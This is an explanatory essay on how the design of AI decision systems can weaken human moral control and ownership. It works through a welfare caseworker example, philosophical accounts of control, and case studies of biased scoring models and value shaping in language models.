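# Moral control and ownership in AI systems: how system design can weaken human moral agency

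## What does it mean to control and own a moral decision?

Moral control and ownership in AI systems is a topic in the ethics of technology that concerns how a system's design can leave moral choices with people, weaken their control and ownership of those choices, or take the choices away. Moral agency is the capacity to choose in light of moral reasons and to answer for the choice. Moral control is a person's power to make an outcome depend on moral reasons they can understand and act on. Moral ownership is a relation between a person and a choice in which the choice is the person's own and also shapes who that person becomes.

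*Moral control and ownership in AI systems* (Gonzalez Fabre, Camacho Ibáñez and Tejedor Escobar, 2020) gave the topic its name. It classifies the technical designs of AI systems by how each affects the beliefs, purposes and intentions of the people who rely on it. The topic also draws on the work of philosophers of free will, who have long asked what sort of control makes a person responsible for an action, and on a debate among scholars and policy-makers since about 2013 over how much control soldiers keep when a weapon selects its own targets.

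### One decision, three arrangements

A caseworker in a benefits office must decide whether to suspend a family's monthly payments. The amount depends on the family's income, and the family uses the money to pay the rent. Bank records show several deposits that the parents never declared. The deposits may be wages, in which case the parents have probably cheated, or they may be loans from a grandmother. The rules allow the caseworker to stop the payments while she investigates, or to keep paying and ask for documents. If she stops the payments and the parents are honest, the family may miss the rent. If she keeps paying and they have cheated, she has given away public money that other claimants could have used.

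A person working from a paper file makes the whole decision herself. When software is involved, Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues distinguish three arrangements according to who makes the final decision.

In a *decision support system*, the software informs or recommends and a person makes the final decision. The caseworker opens the file, sees a fraud score of 82 out of 100 and a suggestion to suspend the payment, and chooses whether to do so. A *semi-autonomous system* usually decides by itself but passes control to a person in some situations, which either the software or the person may identify. The software stops or continues most payments without human review, and the caseworker sees only the files it flags as unclear and those she asks for. An *autonomous system* makes all operating decisions without a human operator. The software finds the deposits, computes the score, stops the payment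 and posts the letter, and the caseworker may learn of the case when the mother telephones.

These labels describe how work is divided, and an office could use the same scoring model under any of the three. "Autonomous" means less here than in moral philosophy, where it suggests self-government. A crude program that stopped every payment after an undeclared deposit would count as autonomous, since nobody operates it.

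The three arrangements determine only who acts last. They could be read as a scale of decreasing human control, and Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues do regard decision support as the least troublesome and full autonomy as the most. But a caseworker can act last and still have had very little influence on the result. Explaining how that happens requires a more detailed account of what she does when she decides.

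### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The account that the Madrid group uses comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987). The belief-desire-intention model explains action by beliefs about the world, desired states of the world, and plans to which a person has committed herself. Beliefs and desires relate to the world in opposite directions. A belief aims to fit the world as it is, and so it can be true or false. A desire aims at a change in the world, and so it can be possible or impossible, but calling it false makes no sense. An intention resembles a desire in this respect, with commitment added: the person no longer merely wishes for something, she is going to do it. (Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues would rather speak of "purposes" than of "desires", because the word carries less psychology with it. They keep the usual term.)

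The caseworker believes that the deposits exist, that they look like wages, that the family has no savings, and that an investigation takes about six weeks. She also has beliefs about herself, such as how often she has misread such files. She has competing desires. She wants to protect public money, keep the children housed, and have her supervisor's approval. She also wants to be a fair official, which is a desire about herself more than about the family. She might intend to suspend the payments on Friday unless the parents bring documents first.

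That intention leaves many details open, such as how to word the letter. Bratman treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which inform further reasoning and help people coordinate their actions over time and with one another. Once the caseworker has decided to suspend on Friday, she can stop deliberating about whether to do so and start thinking about whom to warn. Her plan is rational only if it is consistent with her beliefs, her desires and her other intentions. People's plans often lack this consistency, and people may not know all the beliefs they are acting on or where those beliefs came from.

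In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on intention, someone intends to write a book review but has yet to open the book. An intention therefore cannot simply be an action, but philosophers disagree about whether it is anything more than a desire joined to a belief. *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu, 2013) defends the view that it is not. If Sinhababu is right, a software system can shape the caseworker's intentions only by shaping her beliefs and desires. If Bratman is right, her commitment is a separate step, and she can lose control of it even when her beliefs are sound and her purposes are her own.

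The model also suits machines, which is one reason for using it here. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) turns Bratman's account of the roles that intentions play into a formalism that can serve as a specification for artificial agents. Among other things, it makes explicit when an agent may drop a goal. The caseworker drops hers when she receives the grandmother's letter and believes it. A program lifts a suspension when the data meet a condition that its builders wrote or that it learned in training. Both cases have the same logical structure, so we can ask, part by part, what a system has taken over from a person.

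### Ownership in two directions

Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues distinguish the person from the program by how each relates to its own choices. They draw on the Spanish philosopher Xavier Zubiri, who described a person as a kind of reality that is open to defining itself by choosing. When the caseworker suspends the payments, she prefers that act to others she could have chosen. The act is therefore hers, and other people can call on her to answer for it. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues find this familiar direction of ownership already in Aristotle and regard it as a possible ground for legal responsibility.

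A decision also shapes the person who makes it. When the caseworker suspends these payments on this evidence, she becomes a little more the sort of official who does that. Ancient writers on virtue made the same point when they described it as a habit that people build through practice. A caseworker who has weighed several thousand files has shaped her own judgment and conscience, for better or worse.

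Suppose that an autonomous system suspended exactly those payments that a good caseworker would have suspended. No family would be worse off, but nobody would have chosen the individual suspensions, so nobody could answer for them as their author. After ten years, the office would employ no one who had been shaped by making those choices. Zubiri's account gives a reason to see this as a loss, though a person who cares only about results would not, and it is far from clear how much the loss should weigh against a family's rent. The account is also a philosophical claim about persons, and Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues offer no evidence on how quickly officials change when they stop making decisions.

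They add that machines do not relate to their choices as humans do. Engineers must specify a machine completely when they build it, including the rules by which it may later change, so "moral" applies to machines only by analogy. Philosophers disagree about whether this must always be true, but the account of human ownership does not depend on the answer.

### Guidance control

Zubiri's idea explains why ownership matters but doesn't give much of a test for it. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza supplied one in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). As compatibilists, they think a person can be responsible for an action even if earlier causes completely determined it. They therefore look at what actually produced the action, and do not require that the person could have done something else.

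The article on compatibilism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the approach with a story about the musician Frank Zappa. Zappa is playing the banjo because he wants to. Unknown to him, a benevolent demon will make him go on playing if he shows any sign of stopping. He shows none, so the demon does nothing. Zappa lacks *regulative control*, the power to do either of two things, because the demon would have blocked the alternative. But he has *guidance control* because his playing responds to reasons. Without the demon, he would have switched to guitar if Jimi Hendrix had asked him to. Fischer calls the part of Zappa's psychology that produced his playing the "mechanism" of his action, and the theory examines that mechanism and ignores the demon.

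Guidance control requires that the mechanism respond to reasons and that it be the agent's own. Fischer and Ravizza require only moderate responsiveness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art*, a supplement to the article on compatibilism, illustrates this with Matilda, who is waltzing and does not want to stop. She would not stop for 100 dollars but would for 1,000. This pattern is coherent only if she would also stop for 1,001. If she would stop for exactly 1,000 dollars and no other sum, she would fail the test. The pattern must include some moral reasons, but not necessarily all of them. Matilda might hear that her mother has had an accident, admit that she ought to go, and keep dancing. She is then *receptive* to the reason, since she recognises it, but not *reactive* to it, since she does not act on it. This combination makes ordinary blame possible, because she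 knew better and her mechanism was of a kind that can respond to reasons.

The requirement that the mechanism be one's own is harder to define. Fischer and Ravizza say that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. To do so, a person must see that her choices affect the world, accept that others may fairly praise or resent her for them, and have formed both beliefs from suitable evidence. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets this condition, because she knows that she has relied on chance and cannot blame the coin. A caseworker who always accepts the software's suggestion is rather like the coin-tosser, except that everybody knows how a coin works and she may misunderstand how the fraud score works. If she does, she has not taken responsibility for the mechanism she is actually using.

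Critics raise two objections to this part of the theory. Some ask whether a manipulator could implant both the right beliefs and the right history, so that the manipulated person would count as owning their actions. Others object that the condition depends on how people see themselves, so a person might escape responsibility simply by never regarding her conduct as her own, even though others often blame her for that very refusal. The second objection applies to the benefits office. If caseworkers learn from the screens and procedures to think that "the system decides", then on Fischer and Ravizza's account the office may have made them less responsible, though many people would say it has only given them an excuse.

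Guidance control can also establish only so much about outcomes. In Zappa's place, the caseworker studies the file, thinks hard and suspends the family's payments. If she had decided to keep paying, the software would have suspended them overnight. The decision is hers, and the family may fairly hold it against her, but she had no moral control over the outcome because the family would have lost its money whatever she decided. Guidance control is a good test of whether an act belongs to a person, but finding out whether she could have protected anyone also requires looking at the system around her.

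### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) use these ideas in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* to develop a theory of such control. They started from the debate about weapons, where scholars and policy-makers widely agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force but had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough, because a person in the loop may only press a button when a light comes on. Making a real causal difference is not enough either, because the person may not understand the system or may be in no state to respond well. For example, a man with severe agoraphobia stays indoors while somebody outside needs his help. His own mind causes his behaviour, and he even accepts that he ought to go out, but he lacks the rational control that responsibility requires.

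Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose treating the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. They extend Fischer and Ravizza's focus on processes within one person to a whole arrangement of people, software and procedures. They turn responsiveness and ownership into two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

*Tracking* requires that the system respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person would have believed otherwise had the facts been otherwise. Good results can hide a system's failure to track the right property. One image classifier sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake, but it was responding to the snow in most of the wolf pictures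 and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

The same kind of test applies to the benefits office. Suppose the deposits had been loans from the grandmother and everything else had stayed the same. If the score counts deposits regardless of their source, the payments would still have stopped. The suspension then fails to track the reason that matters, even when the parents did cheat and the result happens to be right. No real system will pass such a test every time, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people must set a threshold for how much responsiveness is enough for a given purpose.

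They require a system to track human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, but they do not say whose. A designer's or a legislator's reasons may be enough. The benefits software could therefore be under the meaningful control of a minister who wants suspensions to be quick, while the caseworker who cares about the rent has no such control. Control also does not guarantee good conduct. Their example is a criminal attack that is fully under human control, in which a commander seeks a military advantage by using a weapon that the commander knows cannot comply with the laws of war.

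*Tracing* requires a link from the system's behaviour to at least one person who is fit to answer for it. The idea is modelled on the drunk driver, who is in no condition to control the car when he crashes but is still responsible because he chose to drink earlier that evening, knowing he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea from one person's earlier and later actions to the many people who design and use a system. At least one of these people must be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold him or her to account for those effects.

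This condition is demanding because one person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the engineers who built the fraud score know that it works badly for people with irregular earnings, but assume that caseworkers will correct for this. The caseworkers accept that each suspension is their decision, but assume that the score is reliable. Nobody has all the necessary understanding, even though the group does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same pattern among weapon programmers and commanders, and conclude that it leaves a responsibility gap, a situation in which a system causes harm and no person seems fairly responsible for it. Good records would not close the gap. They provide traceability, the ability to reconstruct how an output came about and which people shaped it, but the reconstruction might well end with an engineer who never thought that she was responsible.

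### Problems and messes

So far the caseworker's question has been whether to suspend. Somebody chose that question, and that choice deserves as much attention as the answer. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues borrow Hester and Adams's (2017) distinction between a problem and a mess. A problem has a definite owner and goal, and solving it rationally means getting as close to the goal as the available resources allow. A mess is a set of linked problems with different owners, in which solving one problem changes the others. Its boundaries are also unsettled, because working on it may reveal new problems and owners.

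Fraud, treated alone, is a problem that the ministry owns, and the ministry wants to lose less money. But the family has trouble with its rent, the landlord has to deal with arrears, the city has to house people after an eviction, and the children's school is affected if they move in the middle of the year. Stopping the payments reduces the ministry's problem and may make all the others worse. The public may even have to pay for emergency housing.

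An office that buys a system to detect fraud has picked one problem out of this mess. It could have bought one that looks for every family receiving the wrong amount, including those that receive too little, or one that looks for tenants about to fall behind on rent. All three might use much the same data, but they would send different letters to different people. The choice may look like a purchasing decision, but it is a moral one because it favours some owners' problems over others'. A system can solve the chosen problem very well without anyone having compared that problem with the others.

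Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues go further and hold that managing any mess requires an agent endowed with morality, "that is, a human person". They seem right that handling a mess raises moral questions, since solving one's own problem affects other people's. But their claim that only a human being could handle it follows only if one already accepts that only human beings are moral agents in the proper sense. A weaker conclusion is enough for practical purposes, namely that somebody who can recognise the other owners' claims should choose the problem and reconsider it when the mess changes.

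### The question that comes before good and bad

In its central thesis, *Moral control and ownership in AI systems* argues that until the middle of the twentieth century, machines extended what people could do and left the morality of action much as it was. AI systems may also replace a moral choice with a machine's operation. The paper therefore argues that one should ask whether the operation is still under human moral control before asking whether it is good or bad. Without that control, it argues, the moral discussion loses its essential meaning, because there is no moral agent whose choice could be discussed.

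The loss can be partial or total. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues describe systems that "condition" an element of moral action or replace it, in a way that people find difficult or impossible to control in practice. The belief-desire-intention model helps identify which element is affected.

- **Beliefs.** The caseworker sees a score of 82 and cannot find out what lies behind it. She still decides, but on a belief that she has no means of checking.
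- **Desires.** The software ranks families by how much money a suspension would save. Whoever chose that quantity has put the ministry's purpose ahead of the purposes that the caseworker would have weighed against it.
- **Intentions.** The software suspends payments by default unless she objects within a day, or it suspends them without her.

The caseworker's loss is total only if she is removed entirely. The other losses are partial, but they can add up. If she takes her beliefs from a score, works towards a target she did not set and confirms a default, she may sign every letter without her own reasons ever affecting the outcome. People may not notice this because she is still part of the process.

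The two accounts disagree about autonomous systems. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues conclude that moral agency is possible only with a person in the loop, and therefore only in decision support and semi-autonomous systems. They allow an exception where the programmers have considered every possible situation, since the programmers have then made all the moral decisions in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that someone remote from the event can have control if the system tracks the right reasons and its behaviour traces to someone who understands it, although they doubt that military commanders currently meet this condition. Their view seems better for the benefits office. Suppose a legislature decides that no payment to a household with children may stop before an official has visited, and an autonomous system applies the rule exactly. The legislators have more control over what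 happens to the family than a caseworker who confirms 200 suspensions a day. They did not need to foresee every situation to have that control, because they understood the rule and its purpose.

The thesis is also a little too strong. A family that loses its home through an error has suffered an injustice whether or not anyone controlled the error, and people can meaningfully say so. Praise or blame for an act, however, does require a controlling agent. If the thesis is limited to praise and blame, the order of questions holds, and an inquiry should find out whether anyone in the office was in a position to act well before it decides that someone there acted badly.

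Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues based their map on the literature and their own reflection, and ran no experiments. Their claims that busy people tend to accept a default, and that an operator grows inattentive when there is little to do, are hypotheses that need separate evidence. They submitted the paper in October 2019, before today's AI agents came into use. These systems, now usually built on a language model, plan and carry out many steps with tools. The paper mentions networks of machines that feed decisions to one another, but largely leaves them for later work.

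### Control and responsibility

In a footnote, the three authors also set aside the debate over moral responsibility and accountability. They examine when people lose control and leave open who should bear the consequences. These terms are easy to confuse. Suppose, for example, that the payments stop, the deposits turn out to be loans, and the landlord evicts the family.

Someone had moral control if they could have made the payments depend on where the deposits came from. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame. Accountability requires an institution that can make a particular official give an account of the case and can impose consequences. Answerability is the duty to explain and justify what happened, which a person can have without being at fault. For example, a head of office who started last week has done nothing wrong but may still owe the parents an explanation.

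Different kinds of legal liability require different kinds of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some forms, such as strict liability, require only fairly simple causal control over events, so a court could order the office to compensate the family without finding that anyone there had understood the software. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A government that wants to name a responsible person for every automated suspension can print the caseworker's name on each letter. But if she lacked the relevant control, holding her criminally responsible would be unfair, and prosecutors might struggle to prove the charge.

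## Which moral choices are made before anyone uses the system?

When a caseworker opens a family's file, her screen shows the words "high risk". Other people have already decided which past families the software would learn from, what would count as fraud, how to combine the family's records, and how high the probability must be for the label to appear. Each of these decisions, which the caseworker doesn't see, helps some families and hurts others.

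Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues sort the problems with data by stage: where the data come from, how people process them, how they merge separate sets, how they correct the results for fairness, and how errors from all the stages build up. They give no worked example, but one has since come from Amsterdam, which spent years developing a model to flag welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports examined the code and designed tests that the city ran on its own records (*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*). Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find problems in a higher share of them, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and do better than its own staff. It tried hard to meet these goals, so it is a better test than Rotterdam, where officials admitted that they had never checked whether their model singled out vulnerable people.

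### From old files to training data

Amsterdam trained its model on past investigations, an obvious choice because somebody had checked those cases. But an office mostly checks families it already suspects. If earlier caseworkers looked harder at self-employed cleaners than at retired clerks, the files will contain more cheating cleaners whether or not cleaners cheat more, and a model trained on those files will send investigators back to the cleaners.

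Analysts and their managers usually decide whether past suspicion may count as evidence against new applicants. They may not notice that they are making a moral choice, because the old files are free and a fresh sample would cost money and bother honest people. Amnesty International, in *Automating Suspicion* (2026), objects that governments rely on such "convenience samples" where a social scientist would collect data for the purpose. Amnesty wants states to ban risk profiling in social security, so this is an advocate's reading of the literature, but the point about sampling is a standard one. A caseworker dealing with one family cannot detect a skewed sample, because that requires comparing thousands of files with the population they came from.

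Somebody must then turn each old file into a row of numbers and give it a label. Amsterdam used the label "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. In the benefits office, a father who hid his wages and a father who misread the form might both be labelled "incorrect declaration". Whoever gives both cases the same label has decided that the software will treat confused people as suspects.

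The choice of what to record matters as much. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports recalls its earlier finding that an algorithm in Rotterdam ranked welfare recipients on their clothing and their fluency in Dutch. An official had written down an impression of how a person dressed, and an engineer later decided that the algorithm should use it. Amsterdam's designers were more careful. They used 15 variables and left out gender, ethnic background and other characteristics protected by discrimination law, though they knew that the remaining variables could act as proxies for them. In either city, a caseworker who reads a score has no way of knowing that another official's impression went into it.

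Whoever merges data sets must decide who should suffer when records disagree. Suppose the benefits office joins its own files to tax returns and bank records. The tax office counts income by the year and the benefits office by the month, so a mother who earned well until March and nothing afterwards appears to be lying in June. The contractor who writes the matching program must decide how to handle such cases. He can mark them as unknown, which makes more work for the office, or treat the gap as undeclared income, which harms the mother. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues observe that merged data come from different times and places and were collected for different purposes, and they call for specific techniques to keep the origins traceable. Without these techniques, the caseworker can't tell that the mismatch came from the merge and takes it as a fact about the family.

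### The objective as a choice of purposes

A model needs an objective function as well as data. This is the quantity that its builders design or train it to maximise. The office could ask for a model that maximises correct guesses about fraud, money recovered, or the number of families receiving the right amount. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues stress that choosing this function means settling conflicts between goals, such as speed and safety in a self-driving car, by deciding which indicators matter and how to combine them into one number. An organisation that adopts the system also adopts these purposes, which in the belief-desire-intention model are desires supplied by somebody else.

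The substitution is easy to miss when builders use a proxy, something they can measure in place of the thing they care about. A well-documented example comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it actually predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year.

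Black patients in the data cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, for reasons that probably include poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors. Cost looks like a sensible proxy for illness because sick people need more care, but a program that predicted cost accurately was bound to underrate how sick Black patients were, even without race among its inputs. This program did predict cost accurately. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so anyone who checked the program against its own target would have passed it.

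The hospital automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile of the score, but at that percentile Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a program without this gap by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

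They also trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the target. The highest-risk group was 14.1 percent Black when the model predicted total cost, 21.0 percent when it predicted avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7 percent when it predicted active chronic conditions. The models differed much less in accuracy. For example, the top group chosen by the cost model accounted for 16.5 percent of all spending, and the top group chosen by the illness model for 12.1 percent. A purchaser who compared the models on accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one, although the choice would have noticeably changed which patients nurses were sent to.

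Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but they hardly changed the share of patients who were Black. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and by the reported test that difference could easily be due to chance. Selecting the sickest of those patients would have given 26.9 percent. Changing the algorithm's target had a much larger effect. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined health with cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score fell by 84 percent in national data on 3.7 million people.

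The manufacturer was not careless in predicting cost, since the programme existed partly to save money and the rest of the industry did the same. A hospital director who wanted to cut spending could have openly defended that choice. But the software served a different purpose from the one the hospital announced, and a doctor who saw only the score could not have known this.

### The price of a mistake

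Suppose the benefits office has chosen a good target and the software correctly estimates a 60 percent chance that the family cheated. To decide what to do, the office still needs to know how bad each mistake would be.

Let p be the probability of fraud, C1 the cost of suspending an honest family and C2 the cost of missing a fraud. Suspending the payments has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, because the family is honest with probability 1 − p. Continuing to pay has an expected cost of p × C2. Suspension is the cheaper option when p × C2 is greater than (1 − p) × C1, which rearranges to:

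p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If the office thinks suspending an honest family is nine times as bad as missing a fraud, the threshold is 0.9 and the family keeps its money. If it thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and the payments stop. If it thinks missing a fraud is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.2, and payments stop for this family and for many others that are much more likely to be honest. The evidence about the family is the same in all three cases. In the last two, the caseworker reads "high risk" but isn't told which ratio produced that label, or that anybody chose one.

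Someone ought to have thought carefully about that ratio, since C1 includes the eviction and the change of school, both of which the family bears, but often nobody has. A programmer who leaves the threshold at 0.5 because it is the usual default has unintentionally treated the two mistakes as equally bad. Experts who do estimate the ratio can differ widely. For predictions of reoffending, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that wrongly clearing a dangerous person is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as wrongly flagging a harmless one. Under the formula, ratios of 2.6 and 15 give thresholds of about 0.28 and 0.06. A defendant with a 10% chance of reoffending would be classed as high risk under the second threshold but not the first.

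The formula itself rests on the moral assumption that the two costs belong on a single scale. Someone who believes that no amount of recovered money can outweigh an honest family's right to its rent would refuse to assign a value to C1.

Choices about the data can also undo the choice of threshold. More than half of the files in Amsterdam's training data were labelled "investigation-worthy", while the city's ordinary process had flagged only about 7 percent of people on welfare. Suppose the benefits office trains its model on equal numbers of frauds and honest families, but only 7 in 100 families in its real caseload cheat. A score of 0.6 means the odds of fraud are 3 to 2 in the training files. Multiplying those odds by 7/93 to match the real caseload lowers the probability to about 10 percent, at which the family should keep its money under all three cost ratios. An analyst who balanced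 the sample for technical reasons and forgot to correct for it has overruled whoever set those ratios. Something like this may have happened in Amsterdam, which sent every application with a score above 0.56 to an investigator. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the cut-off was too low in live use, and pointed to the same mismatch between the training data and the real world.

### Which equality to give up

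Builders can adjust a model to treat groups equally, but they first have to decide what equal treatment means. This problem became famous through COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had marked Black people as high risk nearly twice as often as White people. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were true. Chouldechova showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score whose high-risk label is equally reliable for both cannot also have the same error rates for both.

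If half of 1,000 families have cheated and the software misses 20 percent of the frauds, it catches 400 of 500. If 80 percent of the families it flags are frauds, it flags 500 families in all, 100 of them honest. Each of the 500 honest families therefore has a 20 percent chance of being falsely accused.

Now take another 1,000 families, of whom only 200 have cheated, and keep the software exactly as reliable. It catches 160 frauds and flags 200 families, of whom 40 are honest. This time there are 800 honest families, so the chance of a false accusation is 5 percent. Chouldechova's identity states the relation in general:

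false positive rate = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here b is the base rate, the share of the group that has cheated. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged families that have cheated, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of cheating families that the software misses. If two groups have different base rates and the same PPV, they cannot also have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, unless the software makes no errors. In the COMPAS data, which covered 6,150 defendants in one Florida county, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of White defendants reoffended.

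The office can set the rate of false accusations at 5 percent in both groups, but if a flag is to stay equally reliable in both, the software must then miss 80 percent of the frauds in the first group. The office could instead equalise the rates by raising the second group's to 20 percent, but that would help nobody. Chouldechova notes that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The office can use algebra to rule out impossible combinations, but somebody still has to choose among the rest.

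The base rate comes from records made by the people who investigated and labelled the old cases. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues allow for an "unequal ground truth", in which the risk really differs between groups. But an office that looks only at its own files may be unable to tell a real difference from a history of unequal suspicion.

Amsterdam faced this choice with its first model. Lighthouse Reports compared applicants with and without Dutch nationality on four measures.

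| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | What share of flagged people did nothing to justify it? | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does the model flag wrongly? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | What share of blameless people does the model flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |

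The model disadvantaged foreigners on three of these measures and the Dutch on the false discovery rate. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigation evenly and thought the false discovery rate was mainly about efficiency. That is a respectable moral argument, and the city made it openly. An applicant could still reasonably prefer the false positive rate, which is calculated only among people who have done nothing wrong.

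To correct the bias, the city reweighted its training files. Among the files worth investigating, it gave more weight to those of people with a Western nationality and less to those of people with a non-Western nationality, and it did the reverse among the blameless. In tests, the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap in the false discovery rate grew. The city had looked only at nationality, and the gap between full-time parents and everyone else also grew, to the parents' disadvantage. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, which is slightly too strong. The identity rules out equality on every measure at once, but an office can still narrow two gaps together.

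### When errors add up

From June to August 2023, Amsterdam used the corrected model on real applications, and the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than foreigners, and women 22 percent more often than men. It also mostly increased the number of investigations, which it was meant to reduce, and was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city announced in November that it would shelve the project.

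Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues had warned that biases from several stages might combine with consequences that nobody could foresee. Amsterdam fits this warning fairly well. Earlier investigators had applied a vague label, analysts had trained on a sample with too many positive cases, someone had set a cut-off, and a later team had reweighted the files by nationality. Someone had a reason for each step. Nobody chose to burden Dutch women, and Lighthouse Reports could not say which step had caused that burden. When the city re-ran parts of its own analysis, it could not reproduce the original split between training and test data. If the builders cannot retrace these steps, a caseworker who receives only the final flag cannot do so either.

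Amnesty International concludes from cases like this that technical fixes can never completely remove the bias, and that a prediction goal such as fraud builds an institution's priorities into the system even when the data are flawless. The health-cost study partly counters this, because changing what the program predicted removed most of the measured disparity. But that hospital could check its program against blood tests and diagnoses, while a benefits office has only its own investigators' findings to show who has cheated. Amnesty's pessimism is therefore more convincing for fraud than for illness.

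### Values inside language models

The office might now buy an assistant that runs on a language model. It reads the bank records, summarises the case and drafts a letter. The developer has trained the model on a large body of text and then shaped its behaviour in a second stage called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind more likely. The assistant's leanings come from thousands of these examples and comparisons, and from whoever wrote and judged them. They include how much weight it gives to avoiding a wrongful suspension, which no single line of code sets.

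*Value Drifts* (2025) traces how a model's values change over these stages and finds that fine-tuning on examples sets most of those values. Preference training changed little afterwards, apparently because the preferred and rejected answers in standard data sets differ mainly in length, tone and style. The people who collected the examples had therefore probably made the important moral choices before annotators compared any answers.

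When training answers differ in values, post-training can exaggerate the difference. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took American survey questions on which two groups disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans, and built 11 training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%. They trained three small open models on these sets, using five methods. On the questions covered in training, all five methods produced models that favored whichever group had more answers in the training set, and did so more heavily than the data did. The effect shrank when the models reasoned before answering.

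The training method also affected how easily a developer could undo the result. Liu and colleagues trained slanted models further on different mixtures of answers. With supervised fine-tuning, a roughly balanced mixture restored equal alignment. With direct preference optimisation, a popular form of preference training, balanced data left the slant nearly intact, and a strongly slanted model needed a clear majority of opposing answers. Some training sequences that included reinforcement learning did not restore balance with any mixture they tried. Models could also pass their leanings on to smaller models that learned from them, even when the training data contained no explicit questions of opinion. The tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answering multiple-choice questions, so the size of the effect in a commercial assistant is unknown. Still, an engineer who picks a training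 method for speed may also be deciding how hard it will be to remove a slant towards one group's opinions, and the office that buys the product will not be told.

Some developers publish the principles they want their models to follow, in documents called constitutions or model specifications. This is better than a bare score because citizens can read the document and object to it, but the principles do not settle every case. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models in situations where principles conflict, and used differences in their behaviour to locate contradictions and ambiguities in the specifications. *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that when principles conflict or are too vague, annotators and the training algorithm have to resolve the case during training, and have substantial discretion in doing so. Suppose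 a specification requires the assistant to serve the organisation that deploys it and to avoid harming third parties, such as the family. An annotator whom neither the ministry nor the caseworker will ever meet may end up deciding, by comparing two draft letters, how much harm to the family matters.

The deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, makes further moral choices. It can write a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives before the user types anything. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) analyses 1,309 real system prompts and finds that they encode value judgments about how a system should behave. The 109 users it surveyed overwhelmingly wanted transparency and some control over these instructions, but users seldom get either. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) notes that deployers generally keep their prompts private, for commercial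 reasons or to prevent attacks, and that most platforms instruct the model to conceal them. *AISPA* (2026) points out that a user therefore often can't tell whether the deployer has told the system to be truthful, to hold back information or to put the company's interests before hers. For example, a supplier of benefits software could write "give priority to recovering public funds", and the caseworker would see only a summary that began with the deposits.

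Even where a fact appears in the prompt can affect a model's output. *Position is Power* (2025) compares how models respond when a person's demographic group is stated in the hidden system prompt and when the user states it. Placing it in the system prompt produced more biased descriptions in every model tested, and the difference grew with model size. It could also move the models' rankings of who should receive resources further from the baseline. An office that puts a claimant's nationality in the system prompt, perhaps only so that the letter is written in the right language, might therefore change the advice without knowing it.

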